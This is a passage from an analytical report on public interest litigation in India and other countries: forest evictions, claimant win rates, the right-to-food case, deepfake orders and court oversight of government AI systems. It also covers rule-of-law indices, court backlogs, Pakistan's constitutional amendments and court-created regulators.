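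Bhuwania was in court in August 2009 when the drivers' union asked for more permits. Salve objected, citing no authority, that auto-rickshaws held up traffic and so made other vehicles pollute more. The judges still sent the question to their expert authority, which recommended lifting the cap. In 2011 they allowed 45,000 new permits, correcting the mistake after 14 years.

People also struggle to defend themselves in a case whose subject keeps changing. Scroll.in reports that hundreds of houses in Madrasi Camp, a Delhi slum, were demolished after a 2024 High Court order in a petition against two builders in a different neighbourhood. The judges had widened the case to cover the whole Yamuna floodplain, and the residents were not parties. In a 2026 judgment published by Supreme Court Cases, the Supreme Court acknowledged that the issues in Delhi's pollution litigation had moved far from the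 original petition. It closed Mehta's vehicle pollution petition on 12 March, according to SCC Online.

Lavanya Rajamani, a scholar of environmental law, raised the problem of participation in a 2007 article on the Delhi air case and a case about city rubbish. She argued that policy "must emerge from a socio political process" rather than from a court, where judges decide who may take part.

### Evictions from the forests

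The Supreme Court's longest forest case had similar effects outside the cities. T. N. Godavarman Thirumulpad complained in 1995 about illegal logging in the Nilgiri hills of southern India. In December 1996 the judges extended the case to the whole country. They held that "forest" had its dictionary meaning, whoever owned the land, and stopped all non-forest activity in forests that lacked the central government's approval. In 2000 they also banned the removal of dead wood and grass from national parks and sanctuaries, where many villagers depended on both.

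The worst harm came from an application by the amicus, again Salve, about people occupying forest land. In November 2001 the judges barred the government from legalising more of these occupations. In May 2002 the environment ministry told the states to evict all ineligible occupants by the end of September. Many of those facing eviction belonged to tribes that had lived in the forests for generations but whose rights officials had never recorded. The ministry later told Parliament that the states had cleared about 150,000 hectares by August 2004. Campaigners estimated that roughly 300,000 families were evicted, but nobody seems to have verified this figure.

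The judges had blocked the usual way for families to make their homes legal, and they had done so without hearing the families, though they had not ordered those evictions. Parliament responded in 2006 with the Forest Rights Act, which let forest dwellers claim their land through a process that starts in their village assembly.

### Which claimants win

Famous cases can't show how the courts treat poor claimants in general. The best available count is in *Public Interest Litigation in India* (2009) by the World Bank economist Varun Gauri, who collected 310 Supreme Court cases, mostly about the fundamental rights of women and children or of disadvantaged castes and tribes. Coders inferred from each judgment whether the case was meant to help better-off people, a category that included professionals, landowners, business people and most civil servants.

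| Period | Better-off claimants who won | Other claimants who won |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 68% | 47% |
| 2000 to 2008 | 73% | 47% |

Before 1990 the poorer group had won more often. Gauri doubts that the change came from poor claimants bringing weaker cases, because their cases would have had to get worse just as those of better-off claimants improved.

Part of the gap probably reflects the type of case. Claimants won 84 percent of the cases about women and children, where most claimants were better off, and 51 percent of the cases about caste and tribe, where most were not. That difference alone would have put better-off claimants about 10 points ahead. The gap in the 2000s was 26 points, and Gauri found the same reversal within the caste cases, so the type of case does not explain all of it.

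The figures are weaker evidence about public interest litigation itself, because the court expressly called only 44 of the 310 cases public interest litigation. The coders could not tell the claimant's class in nearly half of those 44. Some of the caste cases were probably challenges to quotas in jobs and colleges, where a win for a better-off claimant is a direct loss for a poorer group.

Few organisations bring such cases for the poor. In Gauri's sample, groups of any kind filed 15 percent of the cases, or about one a year from the 1970s onwards. Rosencranz and Sahu, in *How effective are environmental PILs*, say that judges' unwelcoming attitude led activists who work with the poor to pursue their causes outside the courts. If so, the critics' charge is partly self-fulfilling, since judges hear even less from the poor when these activists stay away.

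### Cases that reached the poor

India's right-to-food case is the best reply to the critics. In 2001 people were going hungry in drought-stricken Rajasthan while the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court. That November the judges turned eight existing food schemes into legal entitlements. They gave state governments six months to start serving a cooked lunch in every government primary school on at least 200 days a year. Each lunch had to contain at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein.

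Many states missed the deadline by years, but the lunches eventually reached more than 100 million children. The economist Farzana Afridi found in 2010 that pupils in Madhya Pradesh kept between half and all of the extra nutrients, so their families had not fully offset the lunches by feeding them less at home. The judges also appointed commissioners who investigated complaints and reported back. As Gauri notes, the litigation revealed how much grain the government was holding and showed that states could afford programmes they had called too expensive. Parliament passed a food security law in 2013, and the families who lost ration cards in Telangana rely on that law today.

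Like Delhi's factory workers, the hungry did not argue their case themselves. But the petitioners worked with a national campaign that was in touch with them, and the remedy did not take away anyone else's job or home. An order that gives people something can work well even if the judges hear from few of them, though judges need to hear from many more people before they close or remove something.

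Some courts have found ways to hear from the people affected. In 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court combined 108 tutelas (claims to protect constitutional rights) from about 1,150 families whom the country's armed conflict had driven from their homes. It kept the case open and held public hearings at which organisations of displaced people could answer the officials. It also relied on a commission of civil society groups, which surveyed displaced households independently of the government. The hearings gave the judges better information, and spending on displaced people rose sharply, but the surveys still found almost all of them poor.

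The Delhi High Court did something similar on a smaller scale in *Ajay Maken v. Union of India*. In December 2015 railway officials and police demolished 1,200 huts that sheltered nearly 5,000 people. A politician brought the petition, and two residents later joined it. In 2019 the judges held that authorities must survey and consult residents before evicting them.

India's Supreme Court already expects officials to hear the public. In 2024 it struck down an exemption from environmental rules because the government had skipped the usual notice and comment. According to SCC Online, the judges wrote that citizens are major stakeholders in such matters. The court could reasonably apply the same standard to its own orders when they affect thousands of people.

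### Deepfakes of famous people

AI cases in India seem at first to support the critics. While the Supreme Court was sending Goswami's petition on welfare and policing systems back to the government, High Courts were quickly protecting actors and politicians from deepfakes. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) observes that AI reached Indian courts before the law on how to govern it was settled. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the High Courts' deepfake orders, but press and incident reports from August to November 2026 include at least four.

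| Claimant | Court | Reported | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitin Gadkari, government minister | Bombay High Court | August | Platforms must remove deepfakes and defamatory posts and disclose who uploaded them |
| Shruti Haasan, actor | Bombay High Court | 3 September | Interim order to take down the content she had flagged |
| Kangana Ranaut, actor and member of Parliament | Delhi High Court | 12 October | No unauthorised use of her name, image or voice, including in deepfakes |
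| Kriti Sanon, actor | Delhi High Court | 4 November | Interim protection against AI impersonation and explicit deepfakes |

Thapliyal (2026) reported both Delhi orders in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* and *Delhi High Court Protects Actress Kriti Sanon's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*. Reporters mostly write about celebrities, so four news items can't show how often less famous people ask for such orders or how often judges refuse them.

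Comparing these orders with *Goswami* is also a little unfair to the judges, because Goswami wanted rules for every ministry, while Haasan brought a private claim about particular videos and images (Joshi, 2026, *Bombay High Court grants actress Shruti Haasan interim relief*). Several defendants never appeared, and others promised to remove the material once her lawyers sent legible links. The judge could grant what Haasan wanted about a month after she sued, without making any policy.

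S. Q. Masood's challenge to facial recognition in Hyderabad is a closer match to Haasan's case. Both men complained about what others had done with their faces, and both relied on the right to privacy in Article 21. Yet Masood's case still seems to be undecided after almost five years. Some of the difference is legitimate, since the police answered his claim and he wanted to stop a whole system. But a judge could have made an interim order about Masood's own photograph as easily as about an actor's.

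Haasan's case could help other people. Article 21 protects everyone, so a woman with no public profile can cite the same reasoning against an explicit fake, though she would still have to find every copy and pay a lawyer. The Gadkari order is more worrying. According to OECD's *Bombay High Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Content Targeting Nitin Gadkari*, the posts were about the government's policy of blending ethanol into petrol. A fake video of a minister can deceive voters and should be removed, but making platforms name the people who uploaded such material may also frighten honest critics of the policy.

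Courts have also served some of the poorest people in their countries in AI cases, as with the Indian Supreme Court's order to recheck Telangana's cancelled ration cards and the South African ruling on relief grants. Wealthy claimants get quicker orders partly because they bring better-prepared claims against private parties, so free legal help might narrow the gap more than any change in judges' attitudes.

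### People who depend on the system

A judge who halts an AI system may hurt people who benefit from it, as the first halt on Maisha Namba hurt Kenyans waiting for identity cards. Patients are a harder case, because they may not know that software is involved. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. This software is most useful where there are few radiologists.

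Suppose a district takes 10,000 X-rays a month and 200 of the patients have tuberculosis. The software reads every X-ray but misses 20 of the 200. The district's radiologists can read only 3,000 X-rays and would find about 60 cases even if they never made a mistake. If a judge stops the software, about 140 patients a month go undiagnosed instead of 20. The families of the 20 have a reason to sue, but the 140 don't know that a lawsuit could affect them. A better order would keep the software running and have radiologists re-read some of the X-rays it had cleared.

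Welfare software can divide claimants in the same way. If a program approves most applications within a day but wrongly refuses some, a judge who halts it completely makes everyone wait for a clerk. The judge could instead let the program keep approving applications and have a person decide every refusal. This would protect the people it would wrongly refuse without delaying those it approves.

The department that runs the software will tell the judge about the people who benefit, but it also wants to save money and avoid embarrassment. Delhi's factory owners were in a similar position when they argued for keeping their factories open or were content to see them close. The judge therefore needs to hear from the users separately, and could:

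- announce the case where users will notice it, such as by text message, in ration shops or in clinics, and in their own language;
- appoint a lawyer for the people who would lose from a halt, and a different one to advise the court;
- have someone independent ask a random sample of users how long they waited, whether the decision was right and what they would do without the system;
- hold a hearing near where they live, as well as in the capital;
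- let anyone whom the order harms ask for a change by letter, without going through the court's own lawyer.

None of this has to delay an urgent order. A judge could stop a dangerous system for two weeks and use that time to hear from its users before deciding whether to extend the order. The deployer should normally pay for the notices and the survey, because it has the users' contact details and chose to launch the system.

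Making claimants pay when a court wrongly halts a project would be a poor alternative. In *Raunaq International v I. V. R. Construction* (1999), a dispute over a public contract, India's Supreme Court said that someone who stops a project with an interim order and then loses must reimburse the public's costs. That might discourage a rival bidder from suing out of spite, but a garlic peeler who has lost her rice could not take the risk, however good her case.

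## Whether the courts are strong enough, and whether lawsuits build regulators

Public interest litigation can make up for a weak regulator only where the courts are stronger than the regulator. Often they are not, because the same government funds both. A government that leaves a data protection board without members may also leave judgeships vacant or ignore court orders.

### Courts and regulators compared

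The scores below come from the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), for which an American research group surveyed more than 215,000 ordinary people and collected about 4,100 responses from lawyers and scholars. They run from 0 to 1. (The group released its next edition in October 2026, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026).)

| Country | Score in 2025 | Rank of 143 | What its judges have done about technology or pollution |
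|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.54 | 65 | Suspended facial recognition in Buenos Aires; supervised the Riachuelo clean-up |
| Nepal | 0.52 | 72 | Told the government to register social media platforms |
| India | 0.49 | 86 | Ordered field checks of cancelled ration cards |
| Colombia | 0.47 | 95 | Ordered the release of CoronApp's source code |
| Kenya | 0.45 | 102 | Halted Huduma Namba; made Worldcoin delete its iris scans |
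| Pakistan | 0.37 | 130 | Supervised climate policy in Asghar Leghari's case |
| Ethiopia | 0.36 | 132 | None known; a bereaved son sued Meta in Kenya instead |
| Cambodia | 0.31 | 141 | None known |

The overall score is a poor guide to how assertive a country's judges are. Judges in Vietnam, China and Rwanda rarely rule against the government on anything it cares about, yet Vietnam (0.50) and China (0.48) score about the same as India, and Rwanda (0.63) scores far higher. The score also covers crime, corruption and other matters, so the ranks for separate factors are more useful. In 2024 the World Justice Project ranked both India and Kenya higher for constraints on government than for regulatory enforcement.

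| Rank among 142 countries in 2024 | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on government powers | 60 | 89 |
| Regulatory enforcement | 78 | 98 |
| Civil justice | 107 | 81 |

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants courts to stand in for regulators. But limits imposed by judges are only one of six parts of the "constraints" factor, which also covers legislatures, auditors, the press and elections. India also ranks much worse for civil justice, which partly reflects delay and whether people obey judgments, than for regulation. Indian judges have wide powers, but litigants may wait a very long time to benefit from them.

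India's regulators have a similar problem. The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2020-21* (2021) used the same index to argue that India does better than its peers at setting regulatory standards, but that delay, rent-seeking and complicated rules stop those standards from working. If that is right, India already has plenty of rules, and a court that writes another set adds to them.

Courts are also getting weaker in many countries. The World Justice Project's measure of whether judges limit executive power fell in 61 percent of countries in 2025, including Kenya. Across Africa, the impartiality of the judicial system has deteriorated more than any other rule-of-law indicator in the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *So What’s This Democracy We’re Talking About?* (2026) accuses India's government of interfering in the judiciary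 and weakening statutory bodies, including the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals when central agencies refuse requests under the Right to Information Act. Anyone trying to find out how a ministry uses AI may need to appeal to it.

Most known successes come from countries with assertive higher courts. India, Colombia, Kenya, Argentina, South Africa and Brazil all have judges with broad constitutional powers and some practice in ruling against governments. Court oversight may need such judges, or lawyers may just sue, and researchers look, where they expect results. Either way, the known cases provide very little evidence of what a lawsuit would achieve in the weakest states, and nobody has counted the cases that lawyers decided not to file in countries such as Cambodia.

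Even assertive courts may have little public support, which makes it less risky for a president to ignore them. In July 2026 Judge Lawrence Mugambi, who had briefly stopped Maisha Namba, struck down a task force that Kenya's President William Ruto had created two years earlier to audit the public debt. Mugambi ruled that it took over the work of an independent office (allAfrica). Momanyi's *Promises vs Power* reports that critics accuse Ruto's administration of disregarding court orders. An Afrobarometer survey that allAfrica published in June found that half of Kenyans trust the courts, down from 61 percent in 2011. Only 47 percent thought they could afford to take a legal problem to court, and 3 percent said they would go to a formal court.

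### Backlogs and contempt in India

India's Supreme Court had 95,936 cases pending on 28 July 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026). District and lower courts had another 49.8 million, including 81,275 that were more than 30 years old. The High Courts, where people usually challenge a state government, had almost 6.4 million at the end of 2025 (IANS, *Over 4.76 crore court cases pending across India*, 2026). The Supreme Court's backlog has grown about 16 percent since 2024, when it was 82,496 (Moneylife, *Court Case Pendency Rises to 5.39 Crore*, 2026).

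A backlog does not delay everyone equally. Judges can hear an urgent matter within days, and the actor Shruti Haasan obtained an order against deepfakes about a month after she sued. The backlog therefore gives judges a lot of discretion over which cases proceed, and they can delay an awkward one without having to refuse it.

Contempt cases are a more direct sign of whether people obey court orders. In March 2025 the law minister told Parliament that 1,852 were pending in the Supreme Court and 143,573 in the High Courts, according to a news agency report on LatestLY. The Supreme Court's figure was 1,295 in December 2022 (Oneindia's *Nearly 500 cases pertaining to Constitution Bench pending in SC*). The combined total has grown by roughly half since an earlier Law Commission count of about 97,600, which PRS Legislative Research cites.

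These numbers are only a rough guide to disobedience. Some of the accusations in pending cases are wrong or trivial, but many real failures may never reach court, since a family whose new ration card never arrives is unlikely to hire a lawyer and file for contempt. The minister added that the government had no information on the reasons for non-compliance, though he could have asked the government departments that many contempt petitions accuse.

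A department running welfare software faces only a remote threat of contempt. If an official missed a deadline for disclosing error rates, the complaint would probably join more than 140,000 others.

### Pakistan's constitutional amendments

Governments can also take power away from the courts. Under Article 184(3) of Pakistan's constitution, the Supreme Court could hear any matter of public importance that involved fundamental rights, and its judges often opened such cases themselves (suo motu). Parliament ended that in two steps.

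| | Before October 2024 | 26th Amendment, October 2024 | 27th Amendment, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears constitutional cases | The Supreme Court | Special benches within the Supreme Court | A separate Federal Constitutional Court |
| Who chooses those judges | Mainly senior judges | A commission in which judges have no majority | The prime minister advised on the first appointments |
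| Cases that judges open themselves | Allowed | Judges may not go beyond what an applicant asks for | The Supreme Court loses this jurisdiction, and the new court needs an application |

Two of the most senior judges on Pakistan's Supreme Court resigned on the day the 27th Amendment became law (Pakistan Link, *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments*, 2026). One was Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who had supervised the government's climate policy in Leghari's case.

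The government said it wanted to check judicial overreach, reduce the backlog and give Parliament a say in appointments, as other democracies do. Its complaint about overreach had some basis. In 2018, for example, Chief Justice Saqib Nisar set up a public fund to build a dam. The International Commission of Jurists' *New report finds effective “judicial capture” in Pakistan* (2026) accepts that judges had intruded on other institutions and that their appointments lacked transparency, but argues that the government used these grievances as a pretext. The Commission campaigns for judicial independence, so its objection is to be expected, but the new appointment rules are on the public record.

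The order of events also suggests that the politicians were probably worried about elections and power rather than climate policy or software. In July 2024 the Supreme Court, in a majority opinion written by Shah, awarded reserved seats in Parliament to the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister. The 26th Amendment followed three months later. In June 2025 one of the new benches overturned the ruling on the seats, which gave the governing coalition a two-thirds majority in the lower house, and that November the coalition passed the 27th Amendment. People with complaints about climate policy or software now have to take them to the same weakened courts.

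A ban on going beyond the application has some merit, since it would have stopped judges in Delhi from using a petition about stone crushers to close shops. But it would also make algorithms harder to supervise. If a department replaced its software between two hearings, a judge might have no power to ask about the new program until the claimant applied again. The appointment rules are the more serious problem, because claimants can respond to the ban by rewriting their applications, but they have no control over who is appointed as a judge.

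### Fuller's web and Rosenberg's constraints

Some problems may be unsuitable even for a strong and independent court. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued this in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Harvard Law Review, 1978). He called a problem "polycentric" if its parts depend on one another so closely that a decision about one changes all the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellini more, so nobody can sensibly allocate the paintings one at a time.

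Fuller thought courts were distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In a polycentric problem, each possible solution affects a different set of people, so they cannot all take part or even know which solution to argue about. He predicted that a judge who tried to solve such a problem would produce a solution that failed, start consulting outsiders and guessing at facts, or redefine the problem as something a court could handle. India's Supreme Court has arguably done all three. It withdrew its order on power lines in bustard habitat, relied for years on an amicus with no client, and treated part of Delhi's smog problem as a question of what fuel buses burn, which worked at least for the buses.

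Setting the match threshold for ration card software is a polycentric problem. India limits the number of people for whom each state receives subsidised grain. If a judge required stronger evidence before the software linked a family to a car, fewer honest families would lose their cards, but more car owners would keep theirs, and eligible newcomers might have to wait. If the judge instead had a clerk review every match, the clerk would have less time for pension applications.

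Fuller's objection is much weaker against an order to disclose an error rate or to carry out an assessment that a statute already requires. The inventory of government AI systems that Goswami asked for has few interdependent parts. Fuller also accepted that almost every lawsuit is polycentric to some degree, and that the question is how much. So his argument gives judges a reason to prefer simple orders, but it does little to justify refusing every case about a complicated AI system.

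Gerald Rosenberg, an American political scientist, doubts that courts can achieve much social change, even with simple orders. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he argues that the constitution limits the claims judges can accept, that judges are not independent enough to stray far from what politicians want, and that they depend on others to carry out their rulings.

His best-known evidence is about schools. The US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in 1954, yet in the school year 1963–64 only 1.2 percent of black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act and began giving schools large sums that officials could withhold from segregated districts. By 1972–73 the figure was about 91 percent. Critics reply that the 1954 ruling encouraged the civil rights movement, and that judges contributed to the later rise because the Supreme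 Court told school districts in 1968 and 1969 to stop delaying. The figures are strong evidence that the court achieved little by itself in the first decade, but they don't prove that it contributed nothing afterwards.

Rosenberg thought courts could succeed if they had precedent to rely on, support from politicians, and a public that was at least not strongly opposed. They also needed one of four practical advantages:

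- someone rewards people for complying;
- someone makes disobedience expensive;
- businesses can supply the remedy through the market;
- officials who already want to act can use the order as cover.

Delhi's bus order had at least two of these: the daily fines and a market in gas-powered buses. The Riachuelo homes had hardly any. An order to a welfare department might have only the last, and only if someone inside the department was already unhappy with the software.

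### Orders that make an agency negotiate

Columbia law professors Charles Sabel and William Simon reply to both critics in their 2004 article *Destabilization Rights*. They examined American lawsuits over schools, prisons, mental hospitals, police and public housing. In their account, judges had moved from detailed commands towards orders that unsettle a failing agency and make it negotiate.

A claimant in such a case has to prove that the agency persistently fails to meet accepted standards and that ordinary politics will not correct it. The judge then declares the present arrangement unlawful without prescribing a replacement. Officials who would have preferred to do nothing now have to bargain with the claimants. The two sides agree on goals and how to measure them, publish the results, and revise the plan as they learn what works. The judge mainly enforces the duty to negotiate, measure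 and publish.

On this view, judges do not have to understand all of Fuller's web, because the people who know its strands make the adjustments and can undo mistakes. Sabel and Simon add that the wider disturbance may be useful, since a lawsuit against one agency can prompt others to reform. They accept Rosenberg's point that judges depend on others, but expect a ruling to strengthen the officials who already wanted change.

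The theory fits rich countries better than low-capacity states. It depends on an agency that can measure its own performance and claimants who can keep negotiating for years. In Telangana, a small non-profit would be bargaining with a state government and its software vendor, which hold nearly all the information. Sabel and Simon also drew their lessons largely from cases that went fairly well. An agency will bargain seriously only if it expects a worse outcome otherwise, so the judge still needs a credible threat, such as halting all automated cancellations until the parties agree on a plan.

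The best comparison from a poorer country is César Rodríguez-Garavito's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011). It compares three judgments in which Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed the failure of a whole system.

| Judgment | Subject | How the court followed up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Overcrowded prisons | Hardly at all | The government built prisons, but overcrowding returned and the court declared a new crisis in 2013 |
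| 2004 | People displaced by armed conflict | More than 80 further decisions in about six years, with regular public hearings | Spending and official data improved greatly; most displaced people stayed poor |
| 2008 | Health care | Further orders and reports, with less public involvement | By 2012 the state had given poorer patients the same basic insurance package as others |

He concluded that the 2004 judgment had the greatest effect. In that case, the court left the details of policy to the government but set deadlines and monitored them closely. In the prison case, the court told officials what to do and then largely left them alone. Strong monitoring seems to have mattered more than a detailed order.

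Three judgments on different subjects cannot prove this. Displaced people had help from the UN refugee agency, foreign donors and Colombian human rights groups, while prisoners had few allies. The displaced people's allies might have improved policy even without the court, and they also made monitoring easier for the judges by supplying much of the information. But the finding agrees with the Indian river data, in which pollution fell while cases were pending and returned afterwards.

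### Court creations that became statutory bodies

Monitoring can continue after a case ends if the court leaves a working agency behind. India's judges have prompted the creation of several such agencies. In 1996, for example, they told the government to set up a national groundwater authority, which still exists. Those for forests and for Delhi's air have the longest histories.

In May 2002 the judges in the Godavarman forest case created the Central Empowered Committee to hear complaints, inspect sites and report on whether officials were obeying. This gave the court its own inspectors, which it usually lacks. In 2011 the committee's findings on iron ore mines in Bellary, Karnataka, led the judges to stop mining there. They later cancelled the worst leases and let other mines reopen under conditions. In April 2025, after Telangana's government began felling trees on a large site in Hyderabad,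 the judges sent the committee to inspect it, and the committee reported within about two weeks. No Indian court has a comparable body to investigate when the Telangana government's software cancels ration cards.

For most of that time the committee had no permanent legal basis. In September 2023 the environment ministry, with the court's agreement, gave it one under the main environmental protection statute, but the committee lost some of its independence. The ministry now appoints every member, whereas the original committee had included people from outside government. The government must give written reasons if it rejects a recommendation, but the government's decision is final. In January 2024 the Supreme Court told the committee to adopt guidelines for its work, and people can still take disputes to court.

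Delhi's air authority, which Bhure Lal led, had a statutory basis from the start because the central government set it up by official notification in 1998, after the judges pressed it to do so. It lasted 22 years. In October 2020 the Supreme Court asked a retired judge, Madan Lokur, to monitor crop burning around Delhi. The government's lawyer objected and promised a law, so the court suspended the appointment. Two days later the government issued an ordinance that replaced the authority with a Commission for Air Quality Management. Parliament passed a permanent statute in August 2021.

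The commission has much stronger legal powers. It covers Delhi and nearby parts of four states, its directions override those of state agencies, and disobeying it can bring up to five years in prison or a fine of ten million rupees. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court rebuked it for failing to enforce its own directions on crop burning. That November the judges criticised it for delaying the strictest emergency limits during a severe smog, and forbade it to relax them without their permission.

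So lawsuits helped create both bodies, but the government made them statutory to bring court monitors under its control. A court-appointed inspector of welfare software could expect the same treatment. Judges who agree to such a change could insist that members serve fixed terms, that the government not choose all of them, and that every report be published.

### Kenya's data commissioner

Litigation played a smaller part in creating Kenya's data protection office. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act while the Nubian group's challenge to Huduma Namba was pending. The judges then required a working data protection framework, and Immaculate Kassait took office as commissioner in November 2020, two days before the government announced the rollout of the cards. The ruling probably hastened her appointment, but Kenya would very likely have had a commissioner anyway, since the Act required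 one and many countries were copying European data law at the time.

The cases have had a clearer effect on what the office does. Kassait opposed the claimants in the Huduma case but supported them in the Worldcoin case. Her office might have become bolder without the lawsuits as it grew older and hired more staff, and a change of government in 2022 may have made it easier to oppose a foreign company than it had been to oppose a ministry. Still, the court and the regulator helped each other in the Worldcoin case, where the judge relied on the office's findings and had it supervise deletion by companies that had ignored its instructions.

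### Agencies that wait for orders

The opposite worry is that agencies will stop acting until a court orders them to. An official who acts against a powerful company or another department may lose a promotion, while one who carries out a judge's order can blame the judge. Rosenberg sees this protection as an advantage because it helps officials who want to act, but it may also encourage cautious officials to wait for a court order.

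The Delhi commission's behaviour fits this description, though it may simply have feared the farmers' lobby. The Kenyan office is a partial counterexample, because it acted against Worldcoin late but before anyone sued. In India, courts also wait for regulators to act. The Supreme Court sent Goswami's petition to the government, and other judges have referred litigants to a Data Protection Board that has no members. A claimant can then spend years being sent back and forth between courts and regulators.

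The river study by Bhupatiraju and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of whether lawsuits strengthen regulators. On average, rivers did not stay cleaner after the rulings, as they should have if lawsuits normally left stronger regulators behind. There is also little support for the idea that lawsuits make agencies passive, since pollution rose above its earlier level in only some of the estimates. In the average case, the litigation probably left the pollution board much as it was.

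Even where court support does build an agency, that support can be temporary, as the dismissals at Argentina's ACUMAR suggest. Researchers could test this directly for AI by counting the inspections a regulator starts on its own initiative before, during and after a major lawsuit. Kenya's data office already publishes how many audits it carries out, so it would only need to add what prompted each one.

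Judges can reduce the danger by ordering the agency to do its job instead of doing the job for it. In 2024 India's Supreme Court told the states around Delhi to fill the vacant posts on their pollution boards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in May the court began contempt proceedings against senior officials. More than half the posts at Delhi's pollution control committee were still empty. The order was slow to take effect, but it addressed the right problem, and anyone could check compliance by counting staff. A judge could similarly set India's government a deadline for appointing the chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board. Setting that deadline would require no technical expertise, and the duty to appoint them is about as definite as any that courts enforce through mandamus.
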